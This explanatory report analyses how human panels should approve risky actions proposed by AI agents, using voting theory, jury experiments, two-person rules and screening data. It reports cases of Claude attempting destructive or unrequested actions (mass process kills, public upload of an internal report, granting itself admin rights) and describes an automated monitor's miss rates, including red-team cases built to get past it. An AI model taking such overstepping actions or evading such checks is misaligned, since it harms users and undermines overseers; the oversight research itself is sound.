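# How groups of people should review and approve high-stakes AI actions

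## What a review panel decides and how it can fail

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task by acting on other systems, for example by editing files, running commands on a server, sending messages or moving money. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors, describes this ability to act as an important difference between agents and earlier generative AI. An agent's wrong command takes effect when it runs, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer does no harm until somebody relies on it.

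Some of these effects are hard to undo and some are permanent. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes two near misses inside the company in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An automated check stopped both. In one, Claude tried to kill running processes across about two thousand pods (small groups of programs that a server cluster runs as a unit) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress on hundreds of graphics processors. In the other, after a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site.

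Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that neither testing an agent beforehand nor inspecting its work afterwards is enough. An agent is flexible by design, so testers cannot list every sequence of actions it might take. Reviews of finished output miss errors, and they come too late when an action is irreversible. This is the reason for an approval step, in which the agent proposes an action and goes ahead only if people agree.

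A reviewer is a person who approves or refuses an action that an AI agent proposes. A panel is two or more reviewers whose judgments together decide one proposal. Its approval threshold is the number of approvals the proposal needs before the agent may act, such as two of three. Panels with the same members and threshold can still work differently, depending on whether members vote together or in turn, when they see the AI's recommendation, whether they talk to each other, and whether the panel records a minority's objections. Few studies have tested panels that approve an agent's actions, so most of the evidence comes from voting theory, studies of committees, and experiments on people working with AI.

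### The two errors and their costs

A panel can fail by approving an action it should have stopped (a wrongful approval) or by refusing one it should have allowed (a wrongful refusal). The catch rate is the share of harmful proposals that a reviewer or panel refuses. It is a poor measure of quality on its own, because someone who refuses everything has a catch rate of 100%.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals, 20 of them harmful, and each reviewer refuses 60% of the harmful proposals and 10% of the harmless ones. These rates are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. One reviewer working alone refuses 12 of the harmful proposals and approves the other 8. The same reviewer also refuses 98 of the 980 harmless proposals, so only 12 of the 110 refusals, about one in nine, stop anything harmful. Most of the refusals are false alarms because harmful proposals are rare, even though the reviewer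 approves 90% of the harmless ones.

Whether 8 wrongful approvals and 98 wrongful refusals is a good result depends on what each error costs. Let a wrongful refusal cost 1 unit and a wrongful approval cost *r* units. The total cost is then *r* times the number of wrongful approvals, plus the number of wrongful refusals. The lone reviewer can be compared with two policies that need no reviewer at all:

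| Policy | Wrongful approvals | Wrongful refusals | Cost if *r* = 5 | Cost if *r* = 50 | Cost if *r* = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 20 | 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| One reviewer | 8 | 98 | 138 | 498 | 1,698 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 980 | 980 | 980 | 980 |

Each policy does the least harm in one of the three columns. The reviewer prevents 12 wrongful approvals but causes 98 wrongful refusals, so the review is worthwhile only if a wrongful approval does more than about 8 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal (98 ÷ 12). Refusing everything prevents the remaining 8 wrongful approvals but adds 882 more wrongful refusals. If a wrongful approval does more than about 110 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal (882 ÷ 8), an organisation does better to forbid this kind of action than to leave it to one reviewer of this quality.

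Panels face the same trade-off. If the same people cast the same votes, a higher approval threshold can only reduce wrongful approvals and add wrongful refusals. So there is no best procedure until somebody has decided, at least roughly, how bad each error is. The table treats every harmful proposal as equally bad and doesn't count the reviewers' time. It also doesn't reflect that a refusal is often temporary, since a user can revise a proposal and submit it again, but a file leak can't be undone.

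### What one reviewer achieves

Real catch rates can be far below 60%. The largest direct measurement here comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's tool in which Claude writes and runs code for a user. In manual mode, it shows a permission prompt before running a command, and the user approves or refuses. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and the testers knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. This was a planted case, meaning a proposal known to be harmful that is put in the review queue to measure the catch rate and never runs.

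Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic also ran the same commands through its automated check, a classifier that allows or blocks each action. The classifier blocked 937 of them (89%), with no decline over the session, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so using both would have stopped 943.

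Applied to the 20 harmful proposals in the example, the testers' rate would stop about 3 and the automated check's rate about 18.

The 13.6% figure is not a reliable estimate of the catch rate of a serious review. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no code of their own at risk, which may have made them careless. They also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual. It is hard to say which effect was larger. More important for panels, the dangerous command arrived in a stream of routine ones, so the study measured attention under repetition and is a weak guide to how well a reviewer would do with ten minutes to read one proposal.

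Anthropic reports that its own automated check caught more dangerous commands than the human testers did, but it gives no matching figures for the harmless commands that either refused. A strict check can always catch more dangerous commands than a lenient person, so this result alone doesn't show which is better at stopping dangerous commands while allowing harmless ones.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, though less conclusively. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data, and had a model grade the harm in each session. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those under the automated check. Users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, so some of the difference may come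 from the kind of work people do in each.

Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. That doesn't necessarily mean they review carelessly, since a perfect reviewer would approve 98% in the example above, where 2% of proposals are harmful. But users reject 39% of the whole plans Claude presents for approval. People reject plans for many reasons, including disagreement about how to do the job, so 39% doesn't measure how often they catch harmful plans. The difference does suggest that the same users who approve single commands without reading them closely will stop and read when requests are larger and less frequent. This is a reason to show a panel the whole intended operation instead of only its last command.

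Mitchell and colleagues call it "approval fatigue" when people answer so many prompts that they stop paying close attention. They also point to a conflict for the user who answers the prompts, who wants the task finished but is also supposed to guard against it going wrong. A panel can separate these roles by excluding the person who set the task from the approvers. Its members can still become fatigued if they have to review enough proposals.

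The automated check still can't replace people where the stakes are highest. It missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the study. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested it with synthetic cases designed to get past it. The check missed 12% of these at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a business runs on.

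### Which actions go to a panel

Reviewers' attention is limited, and people who get too many approval requests find ways around them. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses the prompts. An organisation that sends every action to a panel should expect similar workarounds, or at least members who approve requests without reading them.

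The natural place to sort actions is the tool call, when an agent asks an outside system to do something. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that a system should decide on permission at each call, because a broad grant at the start of a task is a poor guide to whether the agent should be allowed a particular step an hour later. Their definition of a tool call covers both low-risk reads, such as looking up a record, and high-consequence writes, such as changing one. Software can decide most of these calls, so the remaining task is to pick out the few that deserve several people's time.

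Anthropic checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment, and a panel could reasonably use these categories as a first filter. Anthropic's harm scale from 0 to 10 allows finer sorting. A 0 is a fully reversible action confined to the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file. A 7 is damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database, and a 10 is irreversible harm to the whole company, such as leaking all its source code. Anthropic used the scale to grade sessions after the fact. An organisation could use it in advance and send every action rated 7 or above to a panel, though it would have to choose the threshold based on its own costs.

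Besides severity, it is worth grading how explicitly the user asked for an action, which Anthropic measured on a second scale. In one internal case, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account. Granting that role may be proper in other cases. The warning sign here was the mismatch with the request, which a panel can see only if the proposal includes the original instruction.

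Sorting actions requires checking each one's destination and what it would affect, so a list of forbidden command names is not enough. Sending code to a team's private repository is routine, but using the same command to send it to a public repository can leak it.

Some actions should not go to a panel because no approval should be enough to allow them. Anthropic calls such actions "hard denies", and they include sending secrets or code externally. Its check is designed never to approve them, so a user who wants one has to leave the automatic mode or run the command personally. This applies the refuse-everything policy from the table above to one class of action, where the ratio of harms justifies it.

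The sorting step can also make mistakes, and the panel's own catch rate does not include them. Suppose the sorting step passes on only 15 of the 20 harmful proposals and treats the other 5 as minor. A reviewer who catches 60% of those 15 stops 9, so the system as a whole catches 45% of the original 20. To measure the whole system's catch rate, an organisation has to insert its planted cases before the sorting step, because cases placed directly in the panel's queue test only the panel.

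### Where rules already require two people

Few rules require more than one human judgment on an AI system's output. The European Union's AI Act has such a rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people without their active involvement by comparing their faces, voices or other bodily features with a database. The European Commission's *Biometrics* guidance gives the example of security staff who, after an incident at a stadium, compare camera images with a database to identify offenders. The category excludes unlocking a phone with one's face and face checks at the stadium gate, where visitors step up to the camera to get in.

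Paragraph 5 of the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* forbids an organisation to act on an AI system's remote identification of a person unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This exception is wide, and several of the Commission's examples of remote identification are police work, such as finding a burglary suspect from a private security camera. The rule may therefore not apply in many of the cases where a false match would do the most harm.

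Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, the rule will not apply to this group of systems until 2 December 2027. According to the law firm Cooley, the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026. Systems already on the market before 2 December 2027 come under the rule only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

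According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73*, part of the Act's preamble, a second person is needed because a wrong match can have significant consequences for the person concerned. Under the recital, the two people may come from the same organisation or different ones, one of them may be the system's operator, and it can be enough for the system's logs to record the two verifications automatically. Neither the article nor the recital explains what "separately" means, and the wording allows the second person to know what the first decided. Both people also start from a match that the machine has already proposed, which can pull their judgment towards it. The rule covers identifications rather than actions proposed by an agent, but the sequence is the same, with two people confirming the system's output before anything happens.

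Two-person rules are much older outside AI. The US Air Force's *DAFI91-101* (2020), an instruction on nuclear weapons safety, makes what it calls the two-person concept central to its protection against tampering. The rule is meant to prevent anyone from being alone with a weapon or critical component and able to do something wrong with it. The instruction is stricter than the AI Act about who qualifies. Each team member must hold a certificate of reliability, know the safety requirements of the task and be able to "promptly detect an incorrect act". Two people with only interim certificates may not form a team. The setting differs from that of an approval panel because the team members watch each other do physical work and the danger includes deliberate sabotage. The standard for membership still carries over well, because a second approver who could not recognise a harmful database command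 would add very little beyond a signature.

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls*, a catalogue from the US standards agency, includes a version for computer systems that is closer still to the agent case. Under this control, called dual authorisation, a command runs only after two authorised people approve it. Each organisation lists the commands that need dual authorisation. The catalogue suggests rotating the duty to reduce the risk of collusion. It also says that before adopting the control, organisations should weigh the risk of waiting for two approvals when public or environmental safety needs an immediate response. The Air Force similarly permits deviations in an emergency that immediately threatens people or the security of a weapon. In such an emergency, failing to reach the second approver has the same effect as a wrongful refusal, which may do more harm than a wrongful approval.

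## Majority, unanimity and the single veto

Under the AI Act's two-person rule and NIST's dual authorisation, either person can stop an action by withholding agreement. A panel of three or more can also let an action go ahead despite a member's objection. These are all *k*-of-*n* rules, in which *n* people review the proposal and the agent may act if at least *k* of them approve. When *k* equals *n*, the rule is unanimity and every member has a veto. A majority rule requires approval from more than half, such as two of three. When *k* is 1, only a unanimous refusal stops the action.

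### What each threshold lets through

Suppose each reviewer approves a certain kind of proposal with probability *p*, and the reviewers judge independently, so that one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The probability that the panel approves is then a sum over every number of approvals *j* from *k* up to *n*:

P(panel approves) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) × *p*ʲ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ

Here C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* people out of *n*. When applied to the rate at which individual reviewers approve harmful proposals, the formula gives the panel's rate of wrongful approval. The panel's rate of wrongful refusal is 1 minus the result for harmless proposals. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, used this formula to study how organisations choose projects when evaluators sometimes accept bad ones and reject good ones.

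The reviewers in the running example approve 40% of harmful proposals and 90% of harmless ones. Under a two-of-three rule, a harmful proposal passes if exactly two approve (3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.288) or all three do (0.4³ = 0.064). These probabilities add up to 35.2%, or 7.0 of the 20 harmful proposals. The table gives the results for all three thresholds, with the same cost ratios *r* as before.

| Approvals needed from three reviewers | Wrongful approvals | Wrongful refusals | Cost if *r* = 5 | Cost if *r* = 50 | Cost if *r* = 200 |
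|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 15.7 | 1 | 79 | 785 | 3,137 |
| Two | 7.0 | 27 | 63 | 379 | 1,435 |
| Three | 1.3 | 266 | 272 | 330 | 522 |

Requiring approval from two of three reviewers produces fewer errors of both kinds than a lone reviewer, who approved 8 harmful proposals and refused 98 harmless ones. Requiring unanimity reduces wrongful approvals much further, but it blocks more than a quarter of the harmless proposals. If *r* is 200, forbidding the whole class of action gives a loss of 980, which is lower than the loss from leaving it to one reviewer. A unanimous panel of three reduces the loss to 522, so the organisation can allow some actions that it would otherwise have to ban.

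The size of the panel matters as much as the number of approvals required. Sah and Stiglitz prove that if the required number of approvals *k* stays the same and the panel size *n* grows, approval becomes more likely for good and bad projects alike. Two named approvers who must both agree would let through 3.2 of the 20 harmful proposals. If any two approvals from a pool of five are enough, and the person who wants the action can keep asking until two people say yes, 13.3 get through. A log that records only the approvals would show two signatures under either rule.

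### Condorcet's theorem and weak reviewers

The usual argument for majority voting comes from the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out its two premises for a choice between two options, one of them correct. Voters are right or wrong independently of one another, and each has the same probability of being right, which is above one half. If both premises hold, the probability that the majority is right rises as the group grows (in odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

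On an approval panel, a reviewer can satisfy the second premise without ever stopping a harmful proposal. In the running example, 98% of proposals are harmless, so a reviewer who approves everything is right 98% of the time. The encyclopedia also gives a stricter version of the theorem, which requires better-than-even accuracy in each state of the world separately. For a panel, this means a reviewer must refuse more than half of the harmful proposals and approve more than half of the harmless ones.

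The reviewers in the running example meet this condition, but only narrowly for harmful proposals, and adding more of them helps slowly. Each reviewer alone refuses 60% of harmful proposals. A majority vote refuses 65% with three reviewers and 68% with five, and it would take around 40 to reach 90%.

When each reviewer is right less than half the time, the theorem reverses, and a majority vote does worse than a single reviewer. The testers in Anthropic's study refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands. If three independent reviewers with that catch rate voted by majority, at least two would have to notice the danger, and the panel would catch 5.0%. If any one of them could block the action, the panel would catch 35.5%. These calculations assume independence. Nobody has measured such panels, and real colleagues tend to miss the same things, which would make the veto less effective than calculated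 here.

A majority of weak reviewers can be right more often than a single reviewer while catching fewer harmful proposals. Suppose, for illustration, that each reviewer also refuses 3% of harmless proposals. One reviewer alone is then right about 95.3% of the time, and a majority of three about 97.8%. The improvement comes entirely from fewer false alarms, while the share of harmful proposals caught falls from 13.6% to 5.0%. An organisation that tracked only how often its panel was right would conclude that the panel was working.

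Vetoes help panels of weak reviewers, but a panel large enough to make up for the weakness would refuse too many harmless proposals. To match the 89% that Anthropic's automated check caught, a panel with these rates would need about 15 independent reviewers, each with a veto, and it would refuse about 37% of harmless proposals.

Members also differ in skill, and a majority rule can let the less skilled outvote the most skilled. If one specialist refuses 90% of harmful proposals and two generalists refuse 60% each, a majority of the three refuses 79%, fewer than the specialist alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as the main threat to the idea that larger groups decide better, because each new member helps cancel out individual errors but may lower the average competence.

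### The threshold that costs least

The best threshold lets a proposal through at every vote count where doing so has a lower expected loss than stopping it. Before anyone reviews a proposal, the odds that it is harmful are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. Reviewers approve 40% of harmful proposals and 90% of harmless ones, so each approval multiplies these odds by 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.44, and each refusal multiplies them by 0.6 ÷ 0.1, or 6. Letting the proposal through has the lower expected loss as long as the odds of harm, multiplied by *r*, stay below 1.

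| Votes of three reviewers | Odds that the proposal is harmful | Letting it through is cheaper if *r* is below |
|---|---|---|
| Three approve | 1 to 558 | 558 |
| Two approve, one refuses | 1 to 41 | 41 |
| One approves, two refuse | 1 to 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Three refuse | 4.4 to 1 | 0.23 |

So a panel of these three people should require two approvals if a wrongful approval is between about 3 and 41 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, and unanimity if it is between 41 and 558 times as bad. Above 558, even three approvals are not enough, and the organisation should forbid the action. Nobody can state *r* precisely, but the ranges are wide enough that a rough judgment of whether a leak is ten times or a hundred times as bad as a delay is enough to choose the threshold.

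Two approvals and one refusal put the odds that the proposal is harmful at 1 to 41, slightly worse than the 1 to 49 before review. In this example one refusal outweighs two approvals, because reviewers seldom refuse a harmless proposal and often approve a harmful one. A two-to-one vote for approval from such reviewers is mild evidence against going ahead, though people tend to read it as mild support.

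The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let *h* be the share of harmful proposals, *a* the probability that a reviewer approves a harmless one, and *b* the probability that a reviewer approves a harmful one. The best *k* is the smallest whole number above

[ *n* × ln((1 − *b*) ÷ (1 − *a*)) + ln(*r* × *h* ÷ (1 − *h*)) ] ÷ [ ln(*a* ÷ *b*) + ln((1 − *b*) ÷ (1 − *a*)) ]

as long as that number lies between 0 and *n*. If it is larger than *n*, no vote of this panel justifies the action. Koh (2005), in *Optimal Sequential Decision Architectures and the Robustness of Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, gives an equivalent formula for equally skilled reviewers. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan (1997), in *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations*, had already derived the best rule for a committee of fixed size in a more general setting.

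The costs and the share of harmful proposals enter the formula only through the product *r* × *h* ÷ (1 − *h*). Sah and Stiglitz use this quantity to describe the quality of the projects that reach a committee. When it equals 1, approving everything and refusing everything cost the same. They prove that simple majority is best when the product equals 1 and reviewers are as likely to approve a bad project as to reject a good one. If the product is above 1 and reviewers are more likely to approve a bad project than to reject a good one, the committee should require more than a majority. The condition on reviewers' errors holds in the running example and probably in much real review, where people approve most of what they see.

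Because *h* matters as much as *r*, a good sorting step changes what the panel should do. Suppose software picks out risky actions well enough that one in five of the proposals reaching the panel is harmful. After three approvals, the odds that an action is harmful are still 1 to 46. At *r* = 50, the panel should refuse the action even if all three members approve it, whereas unanimous approval was enough in the unsorted queue. An organisation that improves its sorting therefore needs better reviewers or more of them.

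A larger panel allows a less extreme rule. Sah and Stiglitz show that the best threshold rises with the size of the committee, but by less than the number of people added. If both kinds of error are equally likely, it rises by one approval for every two new members. In the running example it rises a little faster, by about 0.7 per member. At *r* = 50, the best rule for a panel of five is four approvals, which lets through 1.7 harmful proposals and refuses 80 harmless ones, for a total harm of 167. Unanimity among three produces a total harm of 330, of which 266 comes from refusing harmless proposals. Adding two reviewers and letting the panel overrule a lone objector therefore halves the total harm, assuming that the reviewers' errors are independent and not counting their time.

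Koh similarly concludes that requiring everyone's approval, or acting on just one approval, is best only when the panel is barely large enough for its review to be worth having. The condition is slightly looser when panels are limited to whole numbers of people. At *r* = 200 in the running example, one reviewer is too few to justify any approval, unanimity is best for panels of two, three or four, and a panel of five should tolerate one refusal.

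If members differ in skill, the same calculation gives their votes different weights. Suppose a panel consists of the specialist from the earlier example and two generalists, and each member refuses 10% of harmless proposals. At *r* = 50, the panel should stop an action only if the specialist or both generalists refuse it. This rule gives a loss of 171, compared with 282 for unanimity and 235 for a simple majority. Letting the specialist decide alone would give a loss of 198, so most of the benefit comes from the specialist's veto.

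All of these rules depend on the votes being independent evidence. *When Consensus Acquits* considers courts in which some outside party may have captured the judges. A captured court is hardest to tell from an honest one when every judge votes to convict, so the best rule in this model acquits on a unanimous vote to convict and convicts when there is some dissent. The Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, had such a rule. An approval panel is a less likely target for capture than a court, but if an agent's misleading summary could persuade everyone who reads it, a third approval adds much less than the formula implies.

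### Reviewing in stages

Two review procedures can require the same number of approvals but different amounts of work. Sah and Stiglitz compare committees, where everyone evaluates every project, with hierarchies and polyarchies. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval at every level, and each level passes up only the projects it approves. In a polyarchy, a project that one unit rejects goes to another, and it goes ahead as soon as any unit approves it.

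With the same approval rates at each step, a three-level hierarchy makes the same errors as a unanimous panel of three, and a three-unit polyarchy makes the same errors as a panel where one approval is enough. The hierarchy saves effort because nobody reads a proposal after the first refusal. The saving is small in the running example, where the hierarchy needs about 2,690 readings and the panel needs 3,000, because most proposals are harmless and reach the top level. The polyarchy needs only about 1,130 readings but lets through 15.7 of the 20 harmful proposals.

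Few organisations would choose a polyarchy for dangerous actions, but they can create one by accident. If an agent or its user can take a refused request to another approver who doesn't know about the refusal, one approval is enough in practice, whatever the written policy requires.

Hierarchies are also slow. Sah and Stiglitz note that if delay is harmful, a committee suffers least because its members work at the same time. Koh's analysis suggests a compromise. When each further evaluation uses resources, the best procedure is to keep asking for opinions until the votes are clear enough in either direction. The panel can do the first few evaluations at the same time, since it would need them in any case.

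For a two-of-three rule, this means starting with two reviewers and calling in the third only if they disagree. This reduces the work from 3,000 readings to about 2,190. The outcomes are the same as the full panel's only if the third reviewer judges as they would have on that panel, and knowing that they were called in to settle a disagreement may change their judgment.

### Why a veto can weaken a reviewer's vote

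So far, members have simply voted according to what they found. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, argued that under unanimity they may have a reason not to. Their argument concerns juries that need a unanimous vote to convict. For an approval panel, "convict" becomes "approve", an innocent defendant becomes a harmful proposal, and a guilty defendant becomes a harmless one. The argument has these premises:

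1. Members want the same thing and agree on how bad each error is.
2. Each has private evidence that is informative but can mislead, and their errors are independent.
3. They vote at the same time without having shared their evidence.
4. Each casts the vote that leads to the best expected result, given how the others vote.

Under unanimity, a member's vote changes the result only when everyone else approves, because otherwise another member has blocked the action. So a strategic member should vote as if everyone else had approved, and that approval would be strong evidence that the proposal is harmless.

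In the running example with *r* = 20, suppose one reviewer on a panel of three notices a warning sign. If the other two vote on their own evidence and both approve, the odds of harm are 1 to 41, as in the table above. A wrongful approval is only 20 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, so the reviewer does better to approve despite the warning sign.

If everyone approved regardless of the evidence, a reviewer would learn nothing from the others' approvals, and a warning sign would again be a good reason to refuse. In the stable outcome, reviewers who see a warning sign approve only some of the time. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no member can do better by changing only their own vote. In this example, they approve about a third of the time. The panel lets through 4.2 harmful proposals, compared with 1.3 if everyone voted on their evidence, and refuses 185 harmless ones.

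Under unanimity, larger panels let through more of the harmful proposals that the rule is supposed to stop. With twelve members, reviewers who see a warning sign approve about 85% of the time, and 6.2 harmful proposals get through. This illustrates Feddersen and Pesendorfer's result that, under unanimity, the probability of convicting an innocent defendant may rise with the size of the jury. The twelve would also refuse about 167 harmless proposals. If the rule required eight approvals instead, members would have no reason to vote against their evidence, and the panel would let through 1.1 harmful proposals and refuse 4 harmless ones.

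Not every unanimous rule creates this incentive. At *r* = 50, the reviewer with the warning sign should refuse even after assuming that both colleagues approved, because odds of 1 to 41 are then too risky. Honest voting is stable when the threshold is the best one for the stakes as the members see them, and it breaks down when the rule is stricter than they think the stakes justify. Under unanimity, honest voting is stable for a panel of three once *r* is above 41, but for a panel of twelve *r* must be above about 61,000. The problem is therefore unlikely to affect small panels facing very serious harms, and is more likely when many sign-offs are required.

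Sah and Stiglitz had reached a more reassuring conclusion about strategic voting ten years earlier. They found that members do best to follow their evidence if each approves good projects at least half the time and bad ones at most half the time. But they compared only voting with one's evidence and voting against it. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's argument depends on a third option, approving regardless of the evidence.

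### What voters do in experiments

In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) tested whether people reason like this by putting laboratory groups in the position of a jury. Each member received a private piece of evidence about which of two states was true. The experimenters varied the group size (three or six), the rule for conviction (majority or unanimity) and whether members deliberated before voting.

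Many participants voted to convict under unanimity when their own evidence pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts. But juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of what Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model implies. Guarnaschelli and colleagues could account for both the individual votes and the group verdicts with a model in which people respond to incentives but make random errors, and make fewer of them when the consequences are worse. Random errors matter a great deal under unanimity because a single stray vote to acquit prevents a conviction.

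*Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* used larger juries and a higher standard of reasonable doubt than earlier experiments. Its results fit a growing set of experiments in which people vote strategically, but generally less than Feddersen and Pesendorfer predicted. This favours unanimity, because the harm in the calculation above comes from members setting aside their evidence as often as the theory predicts.

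People seem to vote strategically even when they don't know exactly how reliable their evidence is, which real reviewers never do. In *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, Li and Suzuki (2015) withheld the probabilities that experimenters otherwise give participants, and compared how people voted under majority and unanimity. The differences suggested that participants still voted strategically.

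None of these participants was deciding whether to let an AI agent act. Their evidence was a simple signal, whereas a reviewer who finds a suspicious line in a command can show it to the others. A reviewer may also refuse for fear of being blamed if an approved action goes wrong, a motive the shared-interest model leaves out. The effect most likely to carry over is the temptation to assume that a proposal is fine because everyone else has to approve it too.

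Talking before the vote removes much of the problem because the third premise no longer holds. Once members have shared what they found, a reviewer learns nothing new by supposing that everyone else approves. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) adds two features of real trials to Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model: jurors can communicate, and a split jury leads to a mistrial instead of an acquittal. With either feature, honest voting can be stable and unanimity can be the rule that produces the fewest errors. An approval panel could have its own version of a mistrial, in which a disputed proposal goes to a new panel or back to the agent for revision.

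Discussion also changes what the threshold does. Suppose three members at *r* = 20 learn from discussion that two of them saw nothing wrong and one saw a warning sign. They all now face odds of 1 to 41 and prefer to go ahead, so they approve unanimously, the same result as under a two-of-three rule. Similarly, in experiments that allow discussion, unanimity does about as well as majority rule at best. Requiring unanimity after discussion therefore adds less protection than the table of thresholds suggests, unless members weigh the costs differently. If one of them thinks a wrongful approval is 60 times as bad, that member will still refuse, so a unanimity rule holds the whole panel to its most cautious member's standard.

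### Separating a veto from a "no" vote

Under plain unanimity, a member's vague doubt stops an action just as the definite discovery of a problem does. A panel can instead let members approve, refuse or veto, and allow the action if a majority approves and nobody vetoes.

Suppose the running example's reviewers find a definite flaw in 30% of harmful proposals and have only a vague doubt about another 30%. For harmless proposals, suppose the figures are 1% and 9%, which keeps the overall refusal rates at 60% and 10%. If reviewers veto only when they find a definite flaw, a panel of three lets through 4.2 harmful proposals and refuses 51 harmless ones. At *r* = 50, the weighted total of these errors is 259, lower than under either two of three (379) or unanimity (330). At *r* = 200, the total is 883, much higher than the 522 under unanimity.

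The advantage of the veto depends on members keeping it for strong evidence. The rule becomes unanimity again if they veto over every doubt, and a simple majority if they are too reluctant to veto at all. Asking for a specific reason with each veto, such as the line of the command that would do the damage, can help separate strong evidence from doubt.

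## Why a second or third reviewer adds less than expected

The calculations for thresholds and vetoes assumed that reviewers judge independently. Real panels can do much worse because reviewers tend to make mistakes on the same cases (correlated errors). They may also look less carefully because they know somebody else is looking.

### How shared mistakes limit a panel

A simple model shows how much correlated errors matter. With probability *c*, all the reviewers share one judgment, as if one person had voted for everybody. Otherwise they judge independently. If each reviewer misses a share *m* of the harmful proposals, the probability that all *n* of them miss a given one is

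P(all miss) = *c* × *m* + (1 − *c*) × *m*ⁿ

For three reviewers from the running example, who each miss 40% of harmful proposals, this gives a 6.4% chance that all three miss the same one when *c* is 0, and a 23.2% chance when *c* is 0.5. The table shows how many of the 20 harmful proposals get through if every reviewer has to approve.

| Reviewers who must all approve | *c* = 0 | *c* = 0.25 | *c* = 0.5 |
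|---|---|---|---|
| One | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Two | 3.2 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| Three | 1.3 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Five | 0.2 | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| Limit for a very large panel | 0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

The term *c* × *m* doesn't shrink as the panel grows. When *c* is 0.5, at least 4 of the 20 harmful proposals get through no matter how many people sign off, and with three reviewers the number is already close to that minimum.

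Shared judgments also reduce wrongful refusals, from 266 to 182 for a unanimous panel of three, because there are fewer separate chances of a false alarm. But if a wrongful approval is 200 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the panel's total loss rises from 522 to 1,110, which is more than the 980 from forbidding the action. The organisation therefore does better to ban the action when *c* is 0.5, though it would do better to use the panel if the reviewers were independent.

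### Estimates from breast screening

Breast screening provides good field data on how often two experts miss the same thing. In many programmes, two readers examine the same mammograms (breast X-rays), and each decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. A recall is like an approval panel's refusal, and a missed cancer is like a wrongful approval.

In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018) followed 99,013 screenings in the southern Netherlands. Neither reader saw the other's decision, and either one alone could recall a patient. The first reader found 616 cancers and the second found another 82. Both readers missed a further 168, of which 162 were found before the next screening and 6 through a separate check of concerns raised by the staff who took the images.

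The second reader helped, but less than an independent one would have. The first reader caught about 71% of these cancers. At that rate, an independent second reader would have caught about 178 of the 250 the first reader missed, more than twice the actual 82. If both readers were equally skilled, *c* would be about 0.54 based on these counts. The second reader also increased false alarms from 2,312 to 2,842.

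Data from England show the same pattern. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026) analysed mammograms from 401,682 women, which two readers had interpreted separately. Among the 6,856 women with cancer, the first reader passed 49%, the second passed 46%, and both passed 43%. If their errors had been independent, both would have passed only about 23%. The implied *c* is 0.80.

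That figure is probably too high for cancers that were visible at the time, because 2,504 of the cancers counted were found only at the next scheduled screening, normally three years later. Excluding these, on the assumption that both readers had passed all of them, lowers *c* to about 0.46. Both figures are relevant to an approval panel, because the higher one includes cancers that may not have been visible to the readers, and a panel will also face some dangers that its evidence doesn't show.

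The benefit of an extra reader also depends on who that reader is. In a study of eight radiologists, *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, adding a second reader raised the average share of cancers caught from 63.9% to 68.6%. The two radiologists who specialised in breast imaging found 25 of the 37 cancers that only the second reader caught.

### Lapses and hidden dangers

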